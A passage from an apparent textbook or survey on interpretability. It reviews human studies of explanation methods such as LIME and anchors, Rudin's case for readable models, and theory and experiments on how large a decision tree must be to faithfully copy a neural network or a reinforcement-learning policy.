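The researchers who developed LIME and anchors found that these explanations helped people, but independent tests have been less encouraging. Hase and Bansal asked 32 students to predict how neural networks would classify film reviews and incomes, both before and after seeing explanations. They used the change in the students' accuracy to measure how much the explanations helped.

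Three features made this test stricter than earlier ones. The students never saw an explanation of the exact input whose output they had to predict. The network was wrong on half the inputs, so guessing the true label would match its output only half the time. The students also had to answer every question, whereas people in the original anchors study could say "I don't know", an option that favours rules that apply to few inputs.

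Before seeing the explanations, students were correct about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Most similar stored example | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| Edits that change the prediction | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
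| All four combined | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

Only LIME on the income data produced a significant gain. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of test, similar examples also helped significantly with counterfactual simulation, by 9.5 points. Two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so LIME's gain is encouraging but far from certain. The intervals are also too wide to show that the other explanations don't work. For example, Anchors could have improved predictions for film reviews by as much as 11 points or worsened them by as much as 8.

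An anchor can fail to help a reader predict a model's output, as one example shows. A network classed a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and its anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied, and a reader could not tell from it that the prediction had become negative. LIME did no better, because it gave tiny weights to all the words that had changed.

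The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations helped students predict the model's output more accurately, so asking people whether an explanation is clear may be a poor way to find out whether it helps.

### Changing a prediction instead of guessing it

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people more chance to learn about a model. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews, a task on which people are right only about 60% of the time. The participants guessed each prediction, then tried to change it by editing the review, and the model's output updated as they typed. They saw explanations, in the form of highlighted words, on the training reviews but not on the test reviews.

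For one classifier, BERT, some participants saw explanations from LIME or from integrated gradients, a method that uses the model's internal gradients. Others saw weights from a global surrogate, a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained on BERT's predictions for 13,700 reviews. A final group saw those weights and a list of the surrogate's 20 strongest words for each class.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses of BERT's prediction | Test predictions changed by editing |
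| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Surrogate's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Surrogate's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. But the word list clearly helped them change BERT's predictions, probably because that is an easier task. Someone who knows a few words that BERT associates with fake reviews can insert or delete them without knowing how the rest of the text affects the prediction. The surrogate was useful for changing predictions even though it disagreed with BERT on about 12% of the reviews used to measure its fidelity.

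The other classifier was a linear model, so its weights were a perfectly faithful explanation. They still did not help people guess its predictions, which participants got right 54.5% of the time with the weights and 53.1% without. Participants always guessed before seeing the explanation for that review, so the guesses tested what they had learned from earlier reviews. While the weights were visible, people changed 36.7% of the linear model's predictions, compared with 8.2% for people without them. Once the weights were removed, the two groups changed 16.0% and 15.0% of predictions.

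People may also invent reasons why an explanation highlights certain words. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) showed eight people the words a model used to detect deceptive reviews. All eight were confused, and some made up explanations that had nothing to do with the model. When a language model suggested what the words might have in common, they reasoned about broader patterns. Eight people are too few to show how often this happens.

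### How much a wrong explanation matters

With a deep network such as BERT, nobody knows exactly how correct an explanation is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled correctness by inventing the data and the classifier. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines, each with a highlighted section. The supposed AI chose class A if that section contained a certain peak and class B if it contained a valley. The participants had to discover this rule over 20 practice rounds, then predict the class of 20 new lines.

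In the less correct versions, the highlighting was partly in the wrong place. Guessing would give 50%.

| Highlighting that covered the right section | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was significantly lower when the explanation overlapped 70% or 55% with the right section than when it overlapped 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So a slightly wrong explanation may still be useful, while one that is 30% wrong may be almost worthless. Overlap is not the same as fidelity, though, and the threshold could be different for a tree or a list of weights.

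Even with the perfect highlighting, some people's predictions stayed close to chance, while others predicted most of the classes correctly. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw this highlighting could describe the pattern afterwards.

Human tests are expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to predict a model's outputs and found the same ranking as Hase and Bansal did for the income data, with LIME first, anchors second and no explanation last. But with LIME and 1,000 training examples, the program reached 100% accuracy, while people reached 82%. The program's test was much easier because it received the explanation for each input whose output it had to predict, and LIME's weights nearly add up to that output.

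Language models can also stand in for human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanation, in which case a correct prediction does not show that the explanation would help a person.

### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

The mixed results support Rudin's view that people should not rely on explanations of opaque models for important decisions. Her argument has five steps:

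1. If an explanation matched the model on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. An explanation that people need alongside the model must therefore be wrong about some inputs.
3. People can't tell which inputs those are, and a mistake about bail or medical treatment can do great harm.
4. For such decisions, a readable model can usually be about as accurate as an opaque one.
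5. People should therefore train a readable model and use that.

The first step is sound for a surrogate that covers the whole model. The second does not follow for explanations that cover only part of it, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, a sufficient reason is correct for every input it covers and makes no prediction about the rest. Someone who was refused a loan can rely on it even though it cannot replace the model.

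The third step is strongest when people use an explanation to certify that a model is safe. In the bail experiment described earlier, a surrogate with 98% fidelity hid the model's use of race and gender. The step is weaker when people use explanations to look for faults, because they can check a suspected fault by querying the model. If a surrogate wrongly indicates that a classifier relies on email headers, a few queries with the headers deleted will show that it doesn't. LIME and extracted trees have both exposed real faults in this way, and the word list for BERT helped people find edits that changed its predictions.

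This reply only partly answers Rudin, because finding one fault in a model does not show that there are no others, and the model is still opaque after someone repairs it.

Whether the fourth step is true depends on the task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models were as accurate as complex ones. Even at detecting fake hotel reviews, the linear model was right 87.8% of the time and BERT 89.8%. But the soft decision tree for handwritten digits made about four times as many errors as the network it imitated, and no readable model can write or answer open-ended questions nearly as well as a large language model. Rudin names computer vision as an area where readable models could replace opaque ones, so they may not be less accurate on every image task.

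A model's form also does not guarantee that people can read it. Many researchers call linear models interpretable, yet people who had studied the weights of the linear hotel-review classifier could barely predict its outputs. The classifier's advantage is that an auditor can look up the weight of any word and know that the model uses that weight, which a surrogate cannot guarantee.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal as a rule that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate. The paper predicts that this would rule out opaque models in nearly all such cases. Taken literally, the rule would do so even where the opaque model is better, because failing to find a good readable model does not prove that none exists. A more practical rule would require a serious attempt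 to train a readable model and a published comparison of the results.

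## Why a faithful tree can need too many leaves

The distilled trees described earlier had a fixed size, and most disagreed with the network on some inputs. But for many networks, there is also a tree that matches every output exactly. Whether that tree is useful as an explanation depends on how many leaves it needs, and on how much that number falls if we allow some errors.

### An exact copy of a network

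*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to convert a network into a tree with exactly the same outputs. The method is simplest for a network of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs 0, so each unit is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function of the original inputs.

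The tree works out which units are on, one at a time:

1. Test whether the first unit's weighted sum is positive, and make a branch for each answer.
2. On every branch, do the same for the other units in the first layer.
3. Each branch now fixes which first-layer units are on. Use this to rewrite the second layer's sums as weighted sums of the original inputs. The weights differ from branch to branch.
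4. Test the second layer's units, and continue in the same way through the remaining hidden layers.
5. In each leaf, store the linear function that the network computes for that pattern of units.

Converting a network with d hidden units gives a tree of depth d with up to 2ᵈ leaves. The conversion uses the network's weights, so it is not model-agnostic. It also needs piecewise-linear activation functions, because a smooth one would require infinitely many branches for a single unit. The newer method in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) has the same exponential growth in the number of nodes.

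Aytekin's first example is a network trained to compute y = x² from 5,000 values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. It has two hidden layers with two units each, so the full tree has 16 leaves. (The units are "leaky", which means they multiply a negative sum by 0.3 instead of replacing it with 0. The conversion works the same way.) The first layer tests whether x < −1.16 and whether x < 0.32. Most of the 16 leaves turn out to be impossible to reach:

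| Result of the first two tests | Remaining tests | Leaves left, out of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x is 0.32 or more | "x > 1?" can go either way, "x < −0.1?" is always no | 2 |
| x is between −1.16 and 0.32 | "x > 0.54?" is always no, "x < 0.11?" can go either way | 2 |
| x is below −1.16 | "x > 0.39?" is always no, "x < −0.38?" is always yes | 1 |
| x is below −1.16 but not below 0.32 | Impossible | 0 |

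The five leaves that remain describe the network completely:

| x | Network's output |
| --- | --- |
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This is a good explanation. It shows, for example, that the network never learned that squares are symmetric, since it outputs 0.88 for x = −1 and 0.64 for x = 1, when both should be 1.

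But the example has only one input, so its tests are simpler than usual. With several inputs, each test is an oblique split, a test on a weighted sum of features, and each leaf also holds a weighted sum. Suppose a network for 784-pixel images has three hidden layers of 32 units and ten outputs. One path through its tree contains 96 tests with 784 weights each, or 75,264 weights. The network has only 27,456, so reading all of it would be quicker than following a single prediction through the tree.

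### Most patterns never occur

The limit of 2ᵈ leaves assumes that every pattern of on and off units is possible. In the x² example, only 5 of 16 were. A part of the input space where the network computes one linear function is a linear region, and the exact tree needs roughly one leaf per region. (Two patterns can occasionally give the same linear function, but this is rare.)

Some networks have exponentially many regions. One construction produces a sawtooth curve with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that the sawtooth depends on very precise weights. Adding a little random noise to the weights removed most of the teeth.

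They also proved that, in a network with random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. A unit creates a boundary wherever its weighted sum crosses zero, and with random weights the sum rarely crosses zero many times along one line. A typical unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of regions instead of doubling the total.

Training did not change the number of regions much. Hanin and Rolnick trained several networks on handwritten digits, to test accuracies of 95–98%, and counted the regions along lines through the input space. The count started close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training, then rose, but always stayed within a small multiple of its starting value.

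For whole regions of space, the limit depends on the number of inputs, n, as well as the number of units, N. In a second paper, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)ⁿ / n! if N ≥ n, and 2ᴺ if N ≤ n,

where T is a constant that depends on how the weights and biases are distributed. Depth does not appear in the formula. For a single hidden layer, geometry gives the total exactly if the weights are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments:

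C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from N. With 50 units and two inputs, that is 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 regions, compared with a worst case of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with 96 units to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task that rewards complexity. Such a network starts with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and even this training increased the number only slightly.

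Montens's master's thesis from Louvain, *On the number of linear regions in a Rectified Network*, extends the counts to complete trees. Montens builds the tree branch by branch and stops a branch when linear programming shows that no input could satisfy all the tests so far. In networks trained on a task with two inputs, the number of regions grew roughly with the square of the number of units. With four inputs, it grew a little faster than the fourth power. Going from one hidden layer to five raised the exponent for two inputs only from 1.99 to 2.15.

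Montens also derives a formula for the average number of regions, 2·[C(N−1, 0) + … + C(N−1, n)], but its results are too high. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but the formula gives eight. For large networks with few inputs, the error approaches a factor of two. Some of the measured counts may also be too high. One of the thesis's trees has 22 leaves for five units and two inputs, although five lines allow at most 16 regions. A factor of two makes little difference to the main finding, which agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's.

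### Many inputs bring the problem back

These results make exact trees look manageable for networks with two or four inputs, but they offer almost no help with images. If a network has 784 inputs and 96 hidden units, N is smaller than n, so the limit is 2⁹⁶, or about 10²⁹, the same as the worst case.

The growth is also exponential in this case. With a single layer of 96 units in general position, all 2⁹⁶ patterns are possible, because 784 adjustable inputs are enough to make the 96 weighted sums positive or negative in any combination. Widening the layer to 2,000 units gives more than 10⁵⁰⁰ regions. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, gives the same two-part limit.

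Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so most of these regions contain only noise. Aytekin suggests deleting leaves that no training input reaches. A training set of 60,000 images can reach at most 60,000 leaves, which is still far too many to read but far fewer than 10²⁹.

The shortened tree then gives no output for a new image that falls in a deleted leaf. This could happen often, because two different images probably rarely share a leaf. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary was between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units. For 96 units, that is less than 0.02, measured across all 784 pixels together.

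### Why counting regions is not enough

A network with a huge number of regions can still have a small faithful tree. For example, if a network has a billion regions but always outputs a number above 0.5, it puts every input in the positive class, so a tree with one leaf reproduces its classes. The exact conversion shows that a tree of a certain size is enough, but it cannot show that a smaller tree would fail.

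To show that a faithful tree can need too many leaves, we have to prove a lower bound, meaning that every tree below a certain size makes many mistakes. Researchers have proved such bounds for particular functions. The two best-known are for parity and majority, and they apply to yes/no features and ordinary trees that test one feature at a time.

### Parity

The parity of n yes/no features is 1 if an odd number of them are "yes" and 0 otherwise. The earlier model, which called a text positive if it contained both of two words or neither, is two-feature parity with the labels swapped.

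Suppose all 2ⁿ combinations are equally likely. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness*, prove a general result that, for yes/no features, limits a tree with L leaves to being right on at most

1/2 + L / 2ⁿ⁺¹

of the inputs. The proof for this case is short. Consider a leaf whose path has not tested every feature. Changing one of the untested features changes the parity but not the leaf, so the leaf's inputs form pairs with opposite answers. Whatever the leaf predicts, it is right on exactly half of them.

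Only a leaf whose path tests all n features can do better than guessing. Such a leaf contains a single input, which guessing would get right half the time, so the leaf adds at most half an input to the total expected from guessing. A tree with L leaves is therefore right on at most 2ⁿ/2 + L/2 inputs, and dividing by 2ⁿ gives the formula.

With 20 features, a tree with 1,000 leaves is right on at most 50.05% of inputs. A perfect copy takes 1,048,576 leaves, and a tree that is right on 90% of inputs still needs at least 838,861, only a fifth fewer.

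A small network has no such trouble. Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe one that uses threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. Let v_i be a unit that outputs 1 if at least i features are "yes". The parity is then

v₁ − v₂ + v₃ − v₄ + …

If three features are "yes", for example, the first three units output 1 and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Twenty such units are enough for 20 features, and two ReLU units can replace each threshold unit.

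Trees do badly on parity because their branches can never rejoin. Computing parity only requires tracking whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd or even. A decision diagram, in which branches can rejoin, does this for 20 features with 39 tests: one for the first feature and two for each later feature, one for an odd count and one for an even count. Each time a tree tests a feature, it needs a separate copy of all the remaining tests for each answer.

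### Majority votes

Parity is unusual because changing any feature always changes the answer. A majority vote is much more ordinary. With 21 features as votes, the output is 1 if at least 11 of them are "yes". A single threshold unit computes this by adding up the votes and checking whether the total reaches 11.

A tree that gets every input right needs 705,432 leaves. If an input has exactly 11 yes votes, the path to its leaf must test all 11 of them. If the path skipped one, we could change that vote to "no" without changing the leaf, but the correct answer would now be 0. Two different inputs with exactly 11 yes votes therefore can't share a leaf, because each has a yes vote where the other has a no.

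There are C(21, 11) = 352,716 such inputs, so the tree needs at least that many leaves labelled 1. By the same argument, inputs with exactly 11 no votes require at least another 352,716 leaves labelled 0, which brings the minimum to 705,432. A tree that reads the votes in order and stops as soon as one side has 11 has exactly this many leaves.

Kumano and Akutsu prove a more general version for random forests. A forest of 21 trees with one test each computes the vote easily, because each tree tests one vote and the forest takes the majority. They show that a forest of three trees needs at least 1,682 leaves in total, and the same argument gives the number above for a single tree. Distilling a forest into one tree can therefore make the number of leaves explode, just as distilling a network can.

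### Majority votes with some errors allowed

A surrogate does not have to be perfect, so the exact count may exaggerate the problem. Suppose there are many votes, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no" regardless of the others, and a tree reads only a share s of them. Its best guess is whichever side is ahead. For large n, that guess is wrong with probability

arccos(√s) / π.

To derive this, count each yes as +1 and each no as −1. Let A be the sum of the votes the tree has read and B the sum of the rest. For large n, A and B are close to independent normal variables with variances sn and (1 − s)n. The final result depends on the sign of A + B, which has variance n. The correlation between A and A + B is

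sn / (√(sn) · √n) = √s.

The guess is wrong when A and A + B have opposite signs. If we rescale A and B to have equal variance and plot them as a point in a plane, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The lines A = 0 and A + B = 0 cross at the centre at an angle of arccos(√s). The signs differ in two opposite wedges with that angle, which together take up 2·arccos(√s) of the full 2π. This gives the formula.

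| Share of votes read | Share of inputs the tree gets wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% |
| 65% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 98% | 5% |

A tree can choose which vote to read next based on the earlier ones, but this doesn't help, since every unread vote is still a fair coin toss. It can also stop early on some paths, but this reduces the number of tests, not the errors, so a tree with 10% error must still have some paths that read about 90% of the votes.

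Long paths imply many leaves. A leaf at depth k receives 1/2ᵏ of the inputs, so in a tree with L leaves, those more than 10 levels below depth log₂ L together receive less than L / 2^(log₂ L + 10), or about 0.1%, of the inputs. Cutting the tree off at that depth therefore changes its output on at most 0.1% of inputs. For 101 votes and an error of 10%, the shortened tree still has to test about 91 votes, so log₂ L must be at least about 81, which means a surrogate with 90% fidelity needs more than 10²⁴ leaves.

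The theorem by Blanc and colleagues on short rules guarantees short paths only when inputs have small certificates. Every certificate for a majority vote of 101 contains at least 51 votes, so the theorem does not guarantee short paths for this tree.

### The size depends on the permitted tests

All these bounds assume tests on single features. With oblique splits, the same functions become easy:

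| Function | Leaves needed with single-feature tests | Leaves sufficient with oblique splits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity of 20 features | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| Majority of 21 votes | 705,432 | 2 |

For the majority, the tree needs one test, whether the votes add up to at least 11. For parity, it tests whether the sum of the features is at least 10, then whether it is at least 5 or at least 15, depending on the result, and so on. Each of the 21 possible totals gets its own leaf, and no path needs more than five tests.

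A statement that a network "needs" a million leaves is incomplete unless it specifies which tests the tree may use. A sum of 21 votes is easy to understand because every vote counts equally, but a sum of 784 pixels with different weights, as in the soft decision trees, is much harder to read.

Oblique splits do not always help. Kumano and Akutsu cite a proof that even algebraic decision trees, whose tests can multiply features together, need exponentially many nodes to compute the maximum of a list of numbers. The natural method compares the largest number so far with the next one. For 20 numbers, this gives a tree with 19 tests on each path and 2¹⁹ = 524,288 leaves. A network needs only 19 ReLU units, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Again the tree cannot merge branches, even when the largest number so far is the same in each.

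A network never needs to be much larger than an equivalent tree. Kumano and Akutsu show that, for a finite set of inputs, a three-layer network can reproduce any tree or random forest using a number of units proportional to the number of nodes in the tree or forest.

### Do trained networks resemble these functions?

The lower bounds prove that some small networks have no small faithful tree, but not that training on real data produces such networks. Training seems unlikely to produce one that computes parity. Hanin and Rolnick note that gradient descent cannot efficiently learn many of the functions that a network can express, and their trained networks stayed far from the maximum number of regions. Parity is also hard for a greedy tree learner because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, the first tests do not reduce impurity when all input combinations are equally likely.

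Majority votes are a more serious concern because many classifiers add up weak evidence from a large number of features. A sentiment model may combine slight hints from a hundred words, and an image model may combine thousands of pixels. If no feature dominates, a tree that tests one feature at a time has to test many of them.

But the majority bound also assumes that the votes are independent, and real features usually aren't. Suppose 101 people vote, and in each election either 90% of them lean towards "yes" or 90% towards "no". A six-leaf tree that reads three votes and follows their majority is then right about 97% of the time. When the votes are independent, 90% fidelity to the same function takes more than 10²⁴ leaves.

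Small trees sometimes copy networks well, probably mainly because features in real data are often correlated, so a few of them can predict what the rest will add. But like the bail explanation, such a tree may fail when the correlations change.

### Three possible cases

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask what happens if a tree has to work for every input distribution. They fix a classifier and a family of permitted tests, then look at the smallest depth at which some tree achieves a given error on a given distribution. They prove that exactly one of three things is true:

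- For some distribution, no tree of any size gets the error below some level.
- A tree can reach any error on any distribution, but no formula gives a depth that is always enough for a given error.
- There is a single depth, κ, that is enough for every distribution and every error above zero.

The result requires a reasonably simple family of tests, meaning one with finite VC dimension. Tests on single features and on weighted sums both qualify when the number of features is fixed. For richer families, the third case has only the weaker guarantee that depth grows at most in proportion to log(1/error).

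Their example is a classifier that determines whether a point lies inside a ball. In two dimensions, the ball is the inside of a circle, here of radius 1. In the first case, the tree may test only x, so it cannot distinguish the centre, (0, 0), from the point (0, 2) directly above it. On a distribution that produces only these two points, equally often, every such tree is wrong half the time.

If the tree may use any straight line as a test, it can approximate the disc as closely as we like, but some distributions require a very large tree, which is the second case. Suppose the distribution consists of N pairs of points spaced around the circle, with one point of each pair just inside and the other just outside. If the points in each pair are close enough together, a straight line can separate at most two pairs, because it crosses the circle at most twice. The tree gives both points of an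 unseparated pair the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. For an error of 10%, it must separate at least 80% of the pairs, which takes at least 0.4N tests. That is 400 tests for 1,000 pairs, and the number grows without limit as N increases.

In the third case, no inputs ever fall within a gap around the circle. A polygon that fits inside the gap separates the two classes perfectly, whatever the distribution. If the gap runs from radius 1 to radius 1.1, an octagon fits, so eight tests are enough. If the gap is only 0.01 wide, the polygon needs 23 sides.

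Surprisingly, no classifier falls between the second and third cases, for example by needing a depth that grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks. The proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth d can always do slightly better than guessing. If they can, a theorem from game theory implies that a weighted vote of such trees can be right on every input in any finite set. A fixed number of trees, r, is enough. Stacking them, with a copy of the second tree at each leaf of the first and so on, gives one tree of depth r·d, however small the permitted error.

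If no such d exists, then every depth is too shallow for some distribution. Bressan and colleagues mix these distributions into one, giving each a smaller share than the last. Any proposed formula for the depth gives a value that is too small for this mixture.

### What the three cases leave out

The theorem shows that a bound exists, but the bound can be far too large for the tree to be readable. Stacking 21 trees of depth 3 gives a tree of depth 63 with up to 2⁶³ leaves. The ball also becomes hard to approximate as the number of dimensions grows. In 100 dimensions, a flat-sided shape that fits in a gap of 0.1 needs more than 10³⁷ sides.

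For yes/no features, the classification does not separate easy functions from hard ones. A tree that tests all n features can compute any function of them exactly, so every function falls into the third case with a κ of at most n. Parity of 20 features counts as "interpretable" in this theory, at a depth of 20, even though the tree has over a million leaves. Bressan and colleagues extend the result to other measures of size, but the constant can still be enormous.

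Requiring one bound for every distribution can also make a classifier look harder than it is in practice. The disc without a gap falls into the second case because of distributions that crowd around its edge. If the points instead come evenly from a 4 × 4 square centred on the disc, small trees do well:

| Surrogate | Number of tests | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "outside" | 0 | 80.4% |
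| Best square, using single-feature tests | 4 | 96.5% |
| Octagon drawn just around the disc, using oblique splits | 8 | 98.9% |

An auditor usually cares about fidelity on the distribution of inputs the system will receive. On that distribution, a tree small enough to read may be faithful to a network that has an enormous number of regions. Whether such a tree exists depends on what the network learned and how its features are related, so finding out requires building trees of different sizes and measuring their fidelity.

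## How tree size and fidelity trade off in trained networks

Researchers have distilled many networks into trees of different sizes, but few have measured the trees' fidelity. Most report how well the tree does the network's task, such as its accuracy on test images or its score in a game. When the accuracies of both the tree and the network are known, they still set upper and lower bounds on how often the two agree, as with the soft decision trees described earlier. These bounds are close together when the network is almost always right.

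The table below combines results from five studies. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) distilled one network that recognises handwritten digits (MNIST) and another that predicts who will win a game of Connect 4. *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs* (Mouton and Davel, 2022) fitted a separate tree to each layer of networks that recognise digits or clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

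The other three studies concern policies, which choose one action after another to earn as much reward as possible. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) copies networks that drive a racing car or balance a pole on a cart. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) builds trees that play the video game Pong and control the half-cheetah, a simulated running animal. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts small networks into trees that make exactly the same choices.

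| Network's task | Tree | Agreement with the network | Task score, tree / network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Depth 6 | 70–72% | 71.2% / 99.3% |
| Digits | Depth 8 | 80–82% | 81.3% / 99.3% |
| Digits | Depth 10 | 86–87% | 86.6% / 99.3% |
| Digits | No depth limit | 88–89% | 88.3% / 99.3% |
| Connect 4 | Depth 10 | 60–87% | 73.4% / 86.6% |
| Digits, tree fitted to layer 1 | 4,682 tests | 87–92% | 89.6% / about 98% |
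| Digits, tree fitted to layer 7 | 9 tests | At least 95% | 97.9% / about 98% |
| Clothing, tree fitted to layer 1 | Over 8,000 tests | Near 100% on training images | Near 100% / 100% on training images |
| Car racing, one track | Depth 16 | Near 100% | Equal |
| Car racing, three tracks | Depth 20 | Over 99% | Equal |
| Cart-pole | 3 tests | About the same at every depth | 200 / 200 |
| Pong | 127 nodes | Not reported | 20 / 21 |
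| Pong | 769 nodes | Not reported | 21 / 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 nodes | Not reported | 4,014 / 4,189 |
| Mountain car, exact conversion | 3 leaves | 100% | Equal |

The ranges for digits and Connect 4 follow from the two accuracies. None of these networks is a modern language model or a large vision model, so the table does not show how big a tree such a model would need.

### Larger trees, smaller gains

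Going from depth 6 to 7 raised the digit trees' accuracy by 5.7 points, but going from depth 9 to 10 raised it by only 1.4, even though each extra level can double the number of leaves. With no depth limit, the tree still disagreed with the network on at least 11% of the test images.

Liu and colleagues trained that last tree to predict the network's scores for the ten digits. By default, their software keeps splitting until all the images in a leaf have the same scores. Two images almost never have exactly the same scores, so the tree probably had nearly as many leaves as there were training images, about 55,000.

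The plateau may partly reflect a shortage of data, because a larger tree would have needed more examples and the researchers did not query the network on any new images. The kind of test also matters, since the soft tree of depth 8, which uses every pixel in every test, reached 96.8% on the same task.

On Connect 4, accuracy rose from 69.4% at depth 6 to 73.4% at depth 10. These results are weak, since always predicting a first-player win would be right 65.8% of the time.

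A larger tree sometimes matches the network less closely. Dahlin and colleagues also distilled a network for the mountain car task, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The deeper an ordinary tree was, the more it agreed with the network, up to the maximum depth of 9. Soft trees agreed most at depth 5, and deeper ones appeared to overfit the network's answers.

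### Trees fitted to a network's layers

Each split in Mouton and Davel's trees tests whether one unit in a chosen layer of the network is on, rather than testing pixels. To classify an image, someone has to run it through the network as far as that layer and then follow the tree.

The trees were much smaller at deeper layers. In a digit-classification network with ten layers of 100 units, they averaged 4,682 tests at the first layer, 1,341 at the second, 184 at the third and 33 at the fourth. From the seventh layer on, they had nine tests, the fewest that can separate ten digits.

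The trees shrink because the network gradually gives images of the same digit the same pattern of on and off units. At the first layer, the 55,000 training images produced 54,739 different patterns, so nearly every image had its own. At the seventh layer, they produced only 161.

A nine-test tree is easy to read, but it describes only the end of the computation. Each test depends on seven layers of weights that remain opaque. The first-layer tree avoids this problem because a first-layer unit is on exactly when a weighted sum of pixels passes a threshold. But that tree uses each of the 100 units about 47 times on average, and it disagrees with the network on at least 8% of test images.

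Mouton and Davel take the similar accuracy of the networks and the deep-layer trees as a sign that the trees closely mimic the networks. That is plausible, but the accuracies alone guarantee only about 95% agreement.

### Playing well without agreeing

A tree can perform a network's task well without choosing the same actions. In the cart-pole task, a tree with three tests and a network with 38,531 weights both earned the maximum reward of 200. Dahlin and colleagues compared the actions chosen by trees and the network over an evenly spaced grid of positions and speeds, and found that deeper trees agreed with the network no more than shallow ones. They suggest that many situations on the grid rarely arise in play, in which case disagreement there would hardly affect the reward.

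Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) report a clearer case in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*. In the Acrobot task, a policy has to swing up a two-part pendulum as quickly as possible, and scores closer to zero are better. The network averaged −102.0, while a tree with a single test, trained to copy the network's actions, averaged −84.3. The tree scored too much better to be behaving in the same way as the network.

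A policy that agrees with the network more often can also earn less reward. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example that is essentially a corridor with two prizes, one worth 30 behind a door near the left end and one worth 29.5 at the right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere on its route except at the door, so it earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the network at almost every step but earns 29.5.

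Their method, VIPER, therefore concentrates on the states where a mistake would be expensive. It needs the network's estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. If V(s) is the future reward from following the network, each state gets the weight

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

which is the cost of choosing the worst action there. The method then works as follows:

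1. Let the network play, and record the states it reaches and the actions it chooses.
2. Draw a sample of the recorded states, in proportion to their weights, and train a tree on it with CART.
3. Let the tree play, and add the states it reaches to the record, labelled with the actions the network would have chosen.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the tree that does best in tests.

An older method called DAgger works in much the same way but counts every state equally. To score 20 out of 21 in Pong, DAgger needed a tree with 3,459 nodes, while VIPER needed one with 127. For a perfect score, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes and VIPER needed 769. (These counts include leaves, so 769 nodes means 384 tests.) The trees' task was also easier than the network's, because they received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, while the network worked from the screen image.

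*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, so they can still be larger than necessary. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's policy performs badly if a tree cannot imitate the network. The half-cheetah tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned 4% less reward than its network.

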